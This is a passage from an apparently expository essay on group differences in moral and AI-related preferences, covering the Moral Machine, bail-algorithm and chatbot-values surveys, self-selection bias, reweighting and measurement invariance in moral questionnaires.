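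The Google figure is probably the best estimate of the gap, because the sample was the largest and depended least on Pierson's own contacts. She had also chosen the question because it had already produced a gap that replicated, and the first samples to reveal a striking difference tend to exaggerate it. But Pierson points out that people answering Google surveys may have rushed or misunderstood the question, which would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

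Self-interest can't explain all of her results. In the social media sample, women were also more willing than men to accept a less accurate crime prediction program in exchange for smaller racial disparities, averaging 5.0 to the men's 3.9. That gap was as large as the one over science courses, although the question had nothing to do with gender. Racial disparity in criminal justice is, however, a political dispute. When asked whether companies may keep criminal justice algorithms secret, men and women both averaged 2.4.

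Men also leaned more towards using algorithms instead of human judges, by 0.5 to 0.8 points in the three surveys that included the question. Pierson did not count these differences as significant, though they were at least as large as the significant one in the Google sample. These three samples were much smaller, which limited what she could detect.

Personal experience sometimes affects respondents' judgments even when their demographic group does not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues asked online workers about an algorithm that awarded a professional qualification. Workers considered the algorithm less fair when it turned them down, especially if they were women or had less education, but there was no overall difference by gender, age or education. In the bail survey, people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82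 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Only about 48 respondents had attended one, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

The same survey also contains evidence against the self-interest explanation. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected people's age, gender and race to affect how they judged the use of those same traits, but found no support for this. Men rated the use of gender only 0.08 points higher than other respondents (standard error 0.155). White respondents objected more than others to the use of juvenile felonies, even though young people of colour are more likely to be arrested in the United States. The researchers suggest that white respondents may have known about racial bias in juvenile arrests and lowered their ratings to give a socially acceptable answer.

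Political differences were also not always largest on the most contentious subject. Each step to the right on the political scale raised the rating for using race by 0.19 points, about the same as for the current charge and half as much as for juvenile records. This may be because most respondents rated the use of race so low that there was little room for a difference.

### What people want from a chatbot

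Asking people what values they want chatbots to have offers a different kind of test, because they can answer in their own words instead of choosing between options. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a dataset of English-speaking online workers' opinions about language models. Respondents had written two to five sentences instructing an AI how to behave, and a researcher recorded which values each answer mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, although people meant different things by it. No other value appeared in more than a quarter.

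The clearest demographic difference was that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a kind, supportive or friendly AI (standard error 2.4). About 23% of all respondents asked for this. If there were equal numbers of men and women, that would mean about 17% of men and 29% of women. This is a standardised difference of 0.3, and gender would explain about 2% of the variation. Men were also 5.6 points less likely to ask for politeness and 4.1 points less likely to ask for creativity and curiosity.

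People with graduate or professional degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11.9 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included thinking critically and admitting uncertainty. They were 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness. Some regional differences were larger. Respondents from Germanic Europe were 21.4 points more likely to ask for prudence, and those from Nordic countries were 19.2 points more likely to want an AI that adapts to its users. Latin Americans were 13.3 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The regional estimates are less precise, with standard errors of more than five points.

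More than half of the statistically significant differences could be flukes. The appendix contains 16 regressions with about 536 coefficients, of which 46 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 27 on average. The number of flukes may be higher, because the researchers used the same data to choose which categories to keep separate and to test them. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

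The gender difference over warmth is more than five standard errors from zero, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance even in this many tests. The results for prudence among graduates and Germanic Europeans, and for adaptation among Nordic respondents, are also fairly strong, at almost four standard errors. Other results are fragile. In the main text, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that Central and Eastern Europeans were more likely to want adaptation and that sub-Saharan Africans were less likely to ask for diverse viewpoints. Both results are significant there but have a p-value of 0.051 in the appendix.

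They also warn that people may leave out qualities they take for granted. A man who does not mention friendliness might still choose a friendly chatbot over a cold one if asked. Men and women did give warmth different priority when they wrote their instructions, and this gap is larger than the six-point gap over sparing women in the Moral Machine. Yet friendliness is not a major political dispute, and the interests of men and women do not obviously conflict over it.

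Guardrails, the rules that stop an AI from producing certain content, are much closer to a political dispute. Only 11% of respondents mentioned them. Of those, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed feelings. Some opponents complained of censorship or political correctness. Among respondents who mentioned guardrails, men were about 26 points less likely than others to favour them, but this estimate rests on 162 people and has a standard error of 10 points. When the researchers left out the mixed answers, the gap was 21 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. They did not include political leaning, the trait that best predicted ratings of the bail algorithm, in their regressions, so they could not test whether the dispute over guardrails followed party lines.

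## Can self-selection hide group differences?

People found the largest of these surveys online or through friends and decided for themselves whether to take part, so participants may differ from everyone else. If the men and women who enjoy moral dilemmas online resemble each other more than men and women in general do, even a survey of millions will underestimate the difference between the sexes.

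### Who reached the questionnaire

The respondents in the Moral Machine's demographic results had passed through several stages of selection. First, they had to hear of the site. It was available only in English at first, and the team added nine other languages between November 2016 and March 2017. After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw a summary of their choices and could share it with their social network. Friends tend to resemble each other, so sharing probably brought in more people like those already there.

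People who heard of the site still had to be curious enough to visit it and patient enough to finish a session. Those who thought it wrong to rank lives had a reason to leave partway through. Enthusiasts could play as many sessions as they liked.

The last stage was the optional demographic questionnaire. About 586,000 people gave demographic information, and the 492,921 whom Awad and colleagues used to compare groups were about 21% of all visitors. (This is not a response rate, because the team only introduced the questionnaire four months after the site opened.)

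About 70% of these respondents were men, most had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample does not represent whole countries, but argue that it is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first. They add that it is less biased than most samples in psychology and behavioural economics. This is a fair defence for a study of what early buyers want, but a weaker one for a study of whether preferences differ by sex or age, since driverless cars will also share the road with pedestrians who have no interest in them.

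### How selection changes a gap

Suppose two groups differ in some trait, such as willingness to trade one life against another. In both groups, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 in one group and 0.5 in the other. If only people who score above 1 take part in a survey, it will include 16% of the first group, with an average score of 1.53, and 31% of the second, with an average of 1.64. The gap between the averages falls from 0.5 to about 0.12.

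Statisticians call this range restriction. The cutoff removed the low scorers, who were more common in the first group, and the people who remain are similar across groups. Because scores also vary less within each group, the standardised difference falls from 0.5 to a little under 0.25, which is proportionally less than the fall in the raw gap.

If the two groups in this example are equally large in the population, self-selection makes the second group two thirds of the sample. An unbalanced sample can therefore suggest that groups differ in whatever led people to take part. For the Moral Machine, that may just have been an interest in cars or technology, which need not affect whom people would spare.

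Selection is usually more gradual than a cutoff, and it does not always shrink a gap between groups. The table uses an imaginary population in which 60% of women and 50% of men support an option. Its rows differ only in who takes part.

| Who takes part | Women in favour | Men in favour | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Supporters 1.5 times as likely as opponents, both sexes | 69% | 60% | 9 |
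| Supporters 10 times as likely as opponents, both sexes | 94% | 91% | 3 |
| Opponents 1.5 times as likely, among women only | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Supporters 1.5 times as likely, among women only | 69% | 50% | 19 |

When moderate selection works the same way in both sexes, it distorts the averages by nine or ten points but barely changes the gap. This kind of selection narrows the gap much only when it is extreme enough to push both groups towards unanimity. When selection works differently in the two sexes, even a moderate amount can erase the gap or nearly double it. It can also create a gap between groups that agree. If women had been split 50 to 50 like the men, the selection in the last row would have produced a ten-point difference.

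### Why millions of answers do not help

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for who chooses to take part. If the population is evenly split on an option and supporters are 1.5 times as likely to join as opponents, measured support will be around 60% whether the sample is a thousand people or ten million.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

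error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size and n is the sample size. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of answers in the population. It measures how difficult the problem is, because if everyone agreed, one answer would be enough. The middle term measures data quantity and falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The first term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample.

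To derive the formula, we assign each person in the population a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if they are not. The sample average minus the population average then equals the covariance between these numbers and the answers, divided by the fraction sampled, f = n/N. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. It holds however people came to be in the sample.

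*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling holds ρ to about 1/√N, which is 0.00007 for the roughly 232 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016. Using a large election survey, Meng estimated that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. That correlation is still very small, but it is about 76 times the size that random sampling would typically produce.

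Meng then imagines a survey with this defect that reaches 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. For a nearly even race, σ is 0.5, so the size of the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically be just as accurate. The usual calculation would give the large survey a margin of error of 0.06 points, so its confidence interval would fall far from the true value. An error this large would arise if Trump supporters were only about 10% less likely than other voters to respond.

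A larger sample can make the confidence interval more misleading. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if ρ and the fraction sampled stay the same, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

The Moral Machine also had about 2.3 million visitors, but they are a much smaller fraction of the population if the target is humanity. Assuming a round figure of five billion adults, a ρ of 0.005 would make the estimate of an evenly split preference wrong by about 12 percentage points, and the sample would be about as accurate as a random sample of 18 people. People with one view would have to be 1.6 times as likely to take part as people with the other. This value of ρ is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real value for any of the nine preferences. Researchers cannot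 calculate ρ from the sample alone, since it contains nobody who stayed away. They can calculate it when they know the true average for the population, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes for surveys of vaccination, but there is no official record of moral preferences.

### Checks on the Moral Machine's averages

Awad and colleagues could check the last stage of selection directly. They calculated the nine average preferences using only the sessions of people who then answered the questionnaire, and compared these with the results for all visitors. The preferences had the same direction and order, and similar sizes. The results were also much the same when they used only each visitor's first complete session, so the averages did not depend on people who played repeatedly.

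This is good evidence that people who answered the questionnaire had much the same preferences, on average, as other visitors. The earlier stages remain untested, because everyone in the comparison had already chosen to visit. The researchers also could not test the group differences in this way, because they did not know the sex, age or religion of visitors who skipped the questionnaire. Men and women who skipped it may have differed from each other more or less than those who answered.

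Awad and colleagues also tried post-stratification for Americans, which means reweighting the sample to match the population's demographics. They divided people into 300 cells by six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five education levels. Each respondent's weight was their cell's share of the American population divided by its share of the sample, so an older woman without a degree, for example, counted for more and a young male graduate for less. The researchers dropped the 20 cells that had no Moral Machine respondents. Those cells held less than 4% of the population.

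Reweighting changed little except the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest preferences kept their order, and their sizes barely moved.

This result offers limited reassurance, because reweighting can change an average only if the groups in the sample answer differently. Suppose the women in a sample spare female characters in 60% of dilemmas and the men in 54%, which matches the six-point gap in the Moral Machine. If 70% of the sample are men, the overall figure is 55.8%, and reweighting to equal numbers of men and women raises it to 57%. The change is small largely because the gap between the sexes is small, so it cannot be independent evidence that this gap is accurate.

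Reweighting also assumes that women who took part answer like women who did not. Suppose women who would never visit such a site would spare female characters in 70% of dilemmas, while men answer alike whether they visit or not. Because visitors are a tiny fraction of the population, the true averages are about 70% for women, 54% for men and 62% overall. Reweighting gives more weight to the women who visited, but they still spare female characters in 60% of dilemmas. The estimated overall average rises only to 57%, and the estimated gap is still six points when the true gap is 16.

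Awad and colleagues point out this problem and call the assumption strong. They also left religion and politics out of their weights, so they could not correct for a shortage of devout or conservative respondents. They used the weights to re-estimate the nine overall preferences, not the differences between groups.

A survey about Covid-19 vaccination shows how badly weighting can fail. Facebook invited its users to take part, and in India about 25,000 people a week responded. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared their answers with government records. The survey's weights adjusted for age and gender but not education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Between May and September 2021, the weighted estimate of the vaccination rate averaged 71%, while the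 true rate averaged 35%. Better weights would presumably have helped, but Meng warns that weighting rarely makes a self-selected sample as good as a random one, and that very unequal weights add error.

Awad and colleagues are also reassured that countries' answers correlate with their culture and wealth. These correlations show that the answers contain real information about countries, but they could arise even if every national sample consisted of young male graduates, provided that young male graduates differ between countries in the same way as other people do.

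### A representative survey in Sweden

The best way to check a self-selected survey is to ask similar questions of people who did not seek them out. Habla, Kataria and colleagues did this in Sweden in March and April 2017 for *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024). They invited 2,500 members of the University of Gothenburg's online Citizen Panel, chosen to reflect the population by sex, age and education. Of these, 1,317 answered at least one dilemma, making 12,815 decisions in total. Their average age was 49, and 54% were men.

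This sample also involves some self-selection, because the panel's members had already agreed to answer surveys and about half of those invited provided no usable answers. But the dilemmas were part of a longer survey that included four other studies, so people are unlikely to have taken part because of an interest in driverless cars.

In the Swedish dilemma, a rock falls in front of a driverless car. If the car continues, it hits the rock and kills its passengers. If it swerves, it kills people on a pedestrian crossing. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions and saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. When the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, respondents chose to sacrifice the passengers in 78% of decisions. This fell to 61% when the pedestrians were crossing against a red light, and rose to 89% when they were ten-year-old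 children.

These shifts match the Moral Machine's preferences for the young and for people who obey the law. The 78% is harder to compare. The Moral Machine's two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course, and it varied them separately. The Swedish car could spare the pedestrians only by staying on course, so the two preferences reinforced each other. The difference in results may therefore come from the dilemmas rather than the people.

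The evidence supports the finding that the overall average favors sparing the young and the law-abiding, at least in Sweden, but it doesn't support the exact sizes of these preferences. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat their data as the "final word on societal preferences".

Habla and colleagues also tested whether 13 personal characteristics predicted choosing the outcome that saved more lives. Gender, age, university education, income, having children and owning a car had no significant effect. The only significant predictor was having heard of such dilemmas before, which made people about three percentage points less likely to save the larger group. Visitors to a viral website about driverless cars have probably heard of such dilemmas more often than most people, so self-selection may have a small effect of this kind. But with 13 characteristics tested, the association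 could also be due to chance.

Some of these null results are more informative than others. The odds that men would save the larger group were 1.035 times the odds for women. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.20, which corresponds to men being between roughly 2 percentage points less likely and 4 points more likely than women to save the larger group. A large gender difference on this question is therefore unlikely.

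Habla and colleagues did not detect an effect of age, but their data don't show that the effect is small. The odds fell by about 0.6% per year of age, which adds up to a difference of around seven percentage points between otherwise similar people aged 20 and 70. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with one nearly twice that size.

The researchers note that their result for gender differs from the Moral Machine's, but the two surveys measured different things. The Swedish drawings did not show anyone's sex, so the survey could not test the Moral Machine's finding that men and women differ in how strongly they favor sparing women. It also could not test whether religious and nonreligious people differ in how strongly they favor sparing humans over pets, because it included no pets and the researchers did not ask about religion, given how secular Sweden is.

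### How much could selection have hidden?

A survey can have large errors in its averages but only a small error in the difference between two groups. The error in the estimated gap between women and men is the error in the women's average minus the error in the men's, so any error the two averages share cancels out.

Yang and colleagues tested this with the American version of the Facebook survey, which collected about 250,000 responses a week. In their comparison by gender, covering February to May 2021, the survey overstated the overall vaccination rate by about 18 points but misestimated the gap between women and men by only about three. By Meng's measure, the survey was as accurate as a random sample of seven people for the overall rate, and of about 2,000 for the gap.

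A three-point error is still large when the gap is small. Women were typically about seven points more likely than men to be vaccinated, but the survey put the difference at five, understating it by more than a quarter. Some of this error may come from people misreporting their vaccinations. Self-selection may also widen a gap. Pierson's gender gap in recommending science courses was twice as large among people she reached through social media and email as in her Google sample.

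Self-selection that was equally strong in both sexes could not have hidden a gender gap of more than about six points in the Moral Machine. If people who would spare female characters were more likely to take part than others, by the same factor among women and men, the odds of sparing female characters would rise by that factor in both groups. The ratio between the women's odds and the men's would stay the same. The women's 60% and the men's 54% give a ratio of 1.28, and two percentages with that odds ratio can differ by at most about six points.

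Self-selection could have hidden a difference between the sexes if it affected men and women differently. If men were unaffected, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to six only if women who would spare female characters were about half as likely to take part as other women. That seems unlikely, because few people would have thought about this preference before they visited the site. Such selection is more plausible for religion, since some devout people may object to the whole exercise, and their reasons for staying away could also have made their answers different.

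Awad and colleagues measured age and religiosity in standard deviations of their own sample, which can understate the effects of both in the population. A sample with few old people has a narrow spread of ages, so one standard deviation covers fewer years than it would in the population. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 years among respondents and 18 among all adults. A change of five points per standard deviation in the sample would then be nine points per standard deviation in the population, even if respondents answered as other people their age would. Comparing the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents has the same weakness, because the oldest quarter is probably mostly middle-aged when most respondents are in their 20s and 30s.

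Self-selection could therefore have made the six-point gender gap somewhat too small or too large, but it would have hidden a very large gap only if it was strong among one sex in particular. The measured age differences probably understate how much young and old people disagree, and the religious differences are probably too small as well if the sample had too few devout people.

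## Do the questions mean the same thing to every group?

Even a perfectly representative survey can misjudge the difference between two groups if the groups interpret its questions differently. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used test of moral values, measures loyalty partly by asking people how far they agree with the statement "I am proud of my country's history" (Zakharin and Bates, 2021, *Remapping the foundations of morality*). A Black American and a white American may be equally loyal, but slavery and segregation give the Black American a reason to disagree that has little to do with loyalty. The questionnaire would then record a difference in loyalty where there is none. If Black Americans were the more loyal group, the same statement could make the two groups look alike.

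### How an attitude becomes an answer

Psychologists describe the step from attitude to answer with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is at the zero point of the researchers' scale. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one. The error is everything else that affects a particular answer. If it is random, it shrinks standardised differences without favouring any group.

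Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whatever their group. It holds when the intercept and the loading are the same in every group. The table shows what can happen when they differ. Group A has an average attitude of 0, and each row for group B describes a different situation.

| | Average attitude | Intercept | Loading | Average answer |
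|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Group B, same intercept and loading | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Group B, lower intercept | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Group B, lower loading | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Group B, lower intercept and no real gap | 0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

When the question works the same way in both groups, a real gap of 0.5 appears as a gap of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the answers. If group B's intercept is 0.4 lower, the answers show no gap, and a larger sample will only make researchers more confident that the groups agree. In the last row, the same lower intercept creates a gap of 0.4 in the answers of groups that do agree.

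Researchers test for invariance at three levels. The first requires that the same questions go together in both groups. For instance, answers about loyalty should correlate more with one another than with answers about fairness. Researchers can then say that both groups have a similar concept of loyalty, but they can't yet compare scores. The second level also requires equal loadings, meaning that each question is as strongly related to the underlying attitude in one group as in the other. Researchers can then compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as whether loyalty is as closely tied to voting among women as among men. The third level also requires equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers need all three levels to compare averages, and so to claim that men and women barely differ.

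Researchers need several questions to tell whether a low average comes from the attitude or from the intercept. If women score 0.4 higher than men on four questions about care but no higher on a fifth, the fifth probably works differently for the two groups. To test for such differences, researchers fit the equation to all the questions, first letting loadings and intercepts differ between groups and then forcing them to be equal, and check how much worse it fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, follow the convention that a drop of more than 0.01 is substantial.

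### What tests of moral questionnaires have found

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The broadest test of its 20-question version covered 8,055 people in 27 countries. The expected structure failed at the first level of testing. In the first nine countries the researchers tried, the model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two of the concerns, which is impossible and suggests that the questions did not separate five concerns. The researchers could fit a looser structure in six other countries, but it fit worse when they required the questions to work the same way in each country. Requiring equal loadings (how strongly each question reflects its concern) lowered the CFI, a measure of fit on which higher is better, from 0.87 to 0.82. Requiring equal intercepts (each question's baseline score) lowered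 it to 0.62.

De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, list possible reasons for this failure, including the short version of the questionnaire, the fixed order of its questions, and respondents who were less motivated than those in the original study. Many of the original respondents had found the questionnaire on a website for people interested in their own morals. Questions that work well for such enthusiasts may work poorly for everyone else, so self-selection can affect both the results and how accurately the questionnaire measures people's morals.

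In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz report a more favourable result, with the five-part structure holding across 30 societies. According to Zakharin and Bates, they analysed only the questions in which people rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments. The 27-country test mixed these with statements to agree or disagree with. In Zakharin and Bates's list of earlier analyses, the three that used only relevance questions have CFIs of 0.93 or 0.94, while those that mixed the formats range from 0.66 to 0.91. Mixing the formats probably caused part of the poorer fit. But even in the 30-society test, the loadings differed between Western and non-Western societies, so the result does not justify comparing their averages.

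Groups within one country can differ in the same way. Davis and colleagues compared Black and white Americans and found equal loadings but not equal intercepts. They could therefore compare how loyalty relates to other attitudes in the two groups, but not how much each group values loyalty.

The evidence on men and women is mixed. De Buck and Pauwels gave Dutch translations of two questionnaires to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium, 29% of them men. For the 20-question Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they rejected equal loadings for men and women (p < 0.001) and concluded that comparing the two groups' averages would be meaningless. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, evidently by mistake.) On the second questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, people say how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog hard in the head, with answers from nothing up to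 a million euros or "never for any amount of money". For this scale, they did not reject equal loadings, but the points at which students moved from one answer to the next differed between the sexes (p < 0.001).

These p-values do not show that the distortion was large. Forcing equal loadings on the first questionnaire slightly improved its CFI, from 0.70 to 0.72. The more serious problem was that the model already fitted both sexes badly. For the sacredness scale, the last step lowered the CFI by 0.016, a little over the usual limit, and another common index barely changed. De Buck and Pauwels also cite a large New Zealand sample in which the longer version of the questionnaire had equal loadings for men and women, and a study by Nilsson that found acceptable invariance.

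Atari and colleagues wrote the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, partly to solve these problems. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), and has six questions for each of its six concerns. They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries, which gives 114 intercepts for each concern, one per question in each country. They allowed up to a quarter of these to differ noticeably from the rest. Care did best, with 6 that differed. Loyalty passed with 28, the maximum allowed, and purity failed with 45. The worst purity question was whether people should treat the human body "like a temple, housing something sacred within".

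Earlier research with the original questionnaire found that women valued care more than men. With the new questions in the MFQ-2, the difference was 0.03 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.024, so any gap in the new scores is probably below a tenth of a point. Atari and colleagues suggest that some of the old questions measured compassion and nurturing, while the new ones focus on relieving suffering. If so, both results may be correct, because the two questionnaires measure different kinds of care.

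The 19-country test did not establish that the MFQ-2 works equally well for men and women. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) reports that an Italian test published in 2025 did not find equal intercepts for the two sexes. Unequal intercepts could produce small differences in scores. Women in the 19 countries scored 0.09 points higher than men on purity, and a single purity question with an intercept 0.54 points higher for women would be enough to produce that gap. Musa and colleagues plan to recruit about 1,200 Germans and test invariance by gender if the groups are large enough, but they have published only the plan.

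Some researchers test invariance for one set of groups and then compare others. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* (Lee, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) asked 524 health professionals in California, urban France and urban China how far they saw drug misuse as immoral. The questions had the same structure in the three places but not the same loadings. Lee and colleagues nevertheless compared the averages and found the strongest moral disapproval in China. They also found no significant difference between men and women, but they had tested invariance only by country. Men and women may have held similar views, or the questions may have worked differently for the two sexes.

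### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People judge their own character as they judge their height, by comparison with those around them. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. A man 180 centimetres tall will probably call himself tall in a country where the average man is 170, but not where the average is 183. The same effect can influence answers to the MFQ-2, in which people rate how well statements such as "I am empathetic toward those people who have suffered" describe them.

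Suppose women are on average 0.5 points more empathetic than men, but women rate themselves against other women and men against other men. The average woman and the average man will both consider themselves ordinary and give the same answer, so the gap will disappear from the results. If people compare themselves partly with their own sex and partly with everyone, part of the gap will still show up.

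Tests of invariance cannot detect this effect if it applies equally to every question. When people measure themselves against their group's average, the equation becomes:

answer = intercept + loading × (attitude − group average) + error

The higher-scoring group's answers are then lower on every question, in proportion to that question's loading, just as they would be if the group's attitude were weaker. No question stands out, so the questionnaire passes, and researchers conclude that the groups have the same attitude.

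The effect can also distort measurements of the traits that researchers use to define groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine described their own religiosity. Someone who attends a service once a month may feel quite religious in Sweden but not in Nigeria. If a worldwide analysis treats people with very different levels of observance as equally religious, it will probably underestimate how much religion affects their choices.

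Some questions deliberately let respondents set the standard. In *The immorality of too much money*, Trager and Atari (2025) asked 4,351 people in 20 countries, "Is it morally wrong to have too much money?" People in richer and more equal countries, such as Switzerland and Belgium, considered it more wrong. Trager and Atari named no amount because the distribution of wealth varies between countries and individuals. Their question therefore measures how people judge whatever amount they consider excessive, not how they would judge the same amount. Rich and poor respondents in one country could give the same answer while thinking of very different sums.

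Groups may also use the answer scale differently. In Atari and colleagues' data, Japan had the lowest average of the 19 countries on five of the six moral concerns, and Egypt had the highest on five. Japanese respondents scored lower than Egyptians on both equality and proportionality, though these are different and sometimes competing ideas of fairness. Egyptians may hold nearly all moral values more strongly than the Japanese, but they may also be more willing to choose the top of the scale.

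One check is to subtract each country's average across all six concerns from its score on each concern. Egypt scored 4.38 on care and Japan scored 3.03, a gap of 1.35 points. After subtraction, Japan is ahead by 0.10 points, so Japanese respondents give care slightly more priority relative to their other concerns than Egyptian respondents do. The subtraction also removes any real difference in how strongly people hold moral values in general.

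Some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which creates a similar problem. Researchers can counter this by including statements with opposite meanings, so that agreeing with both cancels out in the score. The moral vitalism scale, which measures belief in good and evil as real forces, originally had five statements affirming such forces and three denying them. Rudnev and colleagues dropped the three denials because the eight statements did not have the same structure across countries. This made the scale more consistent but left it with no protection against the tendency to agree.

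### Half of respondents ask for truthfulness

People who answer in their own words do not have to fit their views to a scale, but the researcher has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Most of the 49% who asked for truthfulness in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis simply wanted an AI to be factual, accurate or correct, but those who explained what they meant had different ideas of how an AI should establish the truth.

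Some respondents wanted the AI to gather information from all sides and let users form their own opinions. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Many wanted it to admit when it was unsure. Others wanted unpopular facts without censorship, and one asked the AI to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". On a question where most experts agree and a vocal minority does not, an AI that reports the consensus could satisfy those who wanted expert consensus but would disappoint some of those who wanted all sides or uncensored facts.

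Equal demand for truthfulness in two groups would not prove that they want the same answers. Half of liberals and half of conservatives might ask for it, but the liberals might mostly mean expert consensus and the conservatives mostly facts that they believe experts suppress. This is only a possibility, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's regressions compare how often groups asked for truthfulness, not what they meant by it. Meanings can also differ between countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a project in which Nigerian, German and Japanese participants all wanted AI in education to be accessible, but the Nigerians understood this as good output, while the Germans and Japanese understood it as personalisation.

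The people who sort the answers can also disagree about what they mean. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They differed notably on the kindness and friendliness category, which showed the clearest gender difference. If each coder applied the same rule to men and women, this disagreement does not account for the gap, but a different coder might have found a gap larger or smaller than 12.5 percentage points.

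### Is the problem overstated?

Some researchers think these tests reject too many good questionnaires. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a main cause of failure is the limited range of most survey scales, which makes answers bunch together near the ends. Suppose group B's stronger attitude would raise its answers by one point on a five-point scale. On a demanding question, the average rises from 2.5 in group A to 3.5 in group B. On an easy question, group A already averages 4.6, so group B can be at most 0.4 higher. A test will flag the easy question even though both groups understood it the same way.

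This argument is a good reason not to treat every failed test as evidence of a cultural misunderstanding. Comparing averages is still a problem, because the easy question understates the gap whatever the cause. The argument applies best to groups whose averages are far apart, such as distant countries. If men and women in one country have similar averages and the test still fails, the ends of the scale are a less likely explanation.

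Welzel also argues that researchers should judge a scale by how well it predicts the things it ought to predict. In a reply published in Rudnev (2016), *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he complains that scholars reject scales that predict well merely because the answers do not correlate with one another in the expected way. Strong correlations with the predicted outcomes are evidence that a scale measures something, and they can remain visible across dozens of countries even if each country's average is somewhat wrong. They are weaker evidence about a small gap between two groups. Adding 0.4 points to every woman's answers would change the gap between women and men by 0.4 points but leave all correlations within each group unchanged.

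In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of Welzel and colleagues' central arguments are wrong. The two groups disagree, for example, about what a score is. In the equation above, an attitude causes the answers, so answers to related questions should rise and fall together. Welzel and colleagues treat a value score more like an index that adds up separate components, such as income, housing and health in a measure of living standards. Those components need not correlate. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and do not discuss how much harder it makes checking a scale. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues maintain that a mathematical proof and an empirical example support their account of failed tests.

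Both sides have reason to welcome methods that tolerate some faulty questions. Suppose a scale has five questions, each with a loading of 0.8, and the real gap between two groups is 0.5. Four questions work the same way in both groups, so each shows a gap of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The fifth has an intercept 0.4 lower in the higher-scoring group, so it shows no gap. A plain average of the five gives a gap of 0.32. A model that lets the fifth intercept differ between groups can recover the real gap from the other four by dividing 0.4 by 0.8.

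Researchers call this partial invariance, and under a common rule, two questions that mean the same thing to every group are enough to compare the groups. The method depends on knowing which questions those are. If two questions show a gap and two do not, the groups may really differ in a way the second pair misses, or the first pair may be creating a false difference. Rudnev and colleagues also warn that dropping one constraint after another until the model fits can produce a result that will not recur in new data.

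Researchers used two such methods on the moral vitalism scale, with 3,202 students in 28 cultural groups. Requiring exactly equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.045. When they let two of the five loadings vary, the drop was only 0.011, which they accepted with reservations, but equal intercepts still failed. They then assumed that differences between groups were small instead of zero, nearly all below about 0.2 on a standardised scale. By this standard, enough intercepts were similar for them to compare countries. Belief in forces of good and evil was weakest among Finnish and German students and strongest among students in Indonesia and Texas.

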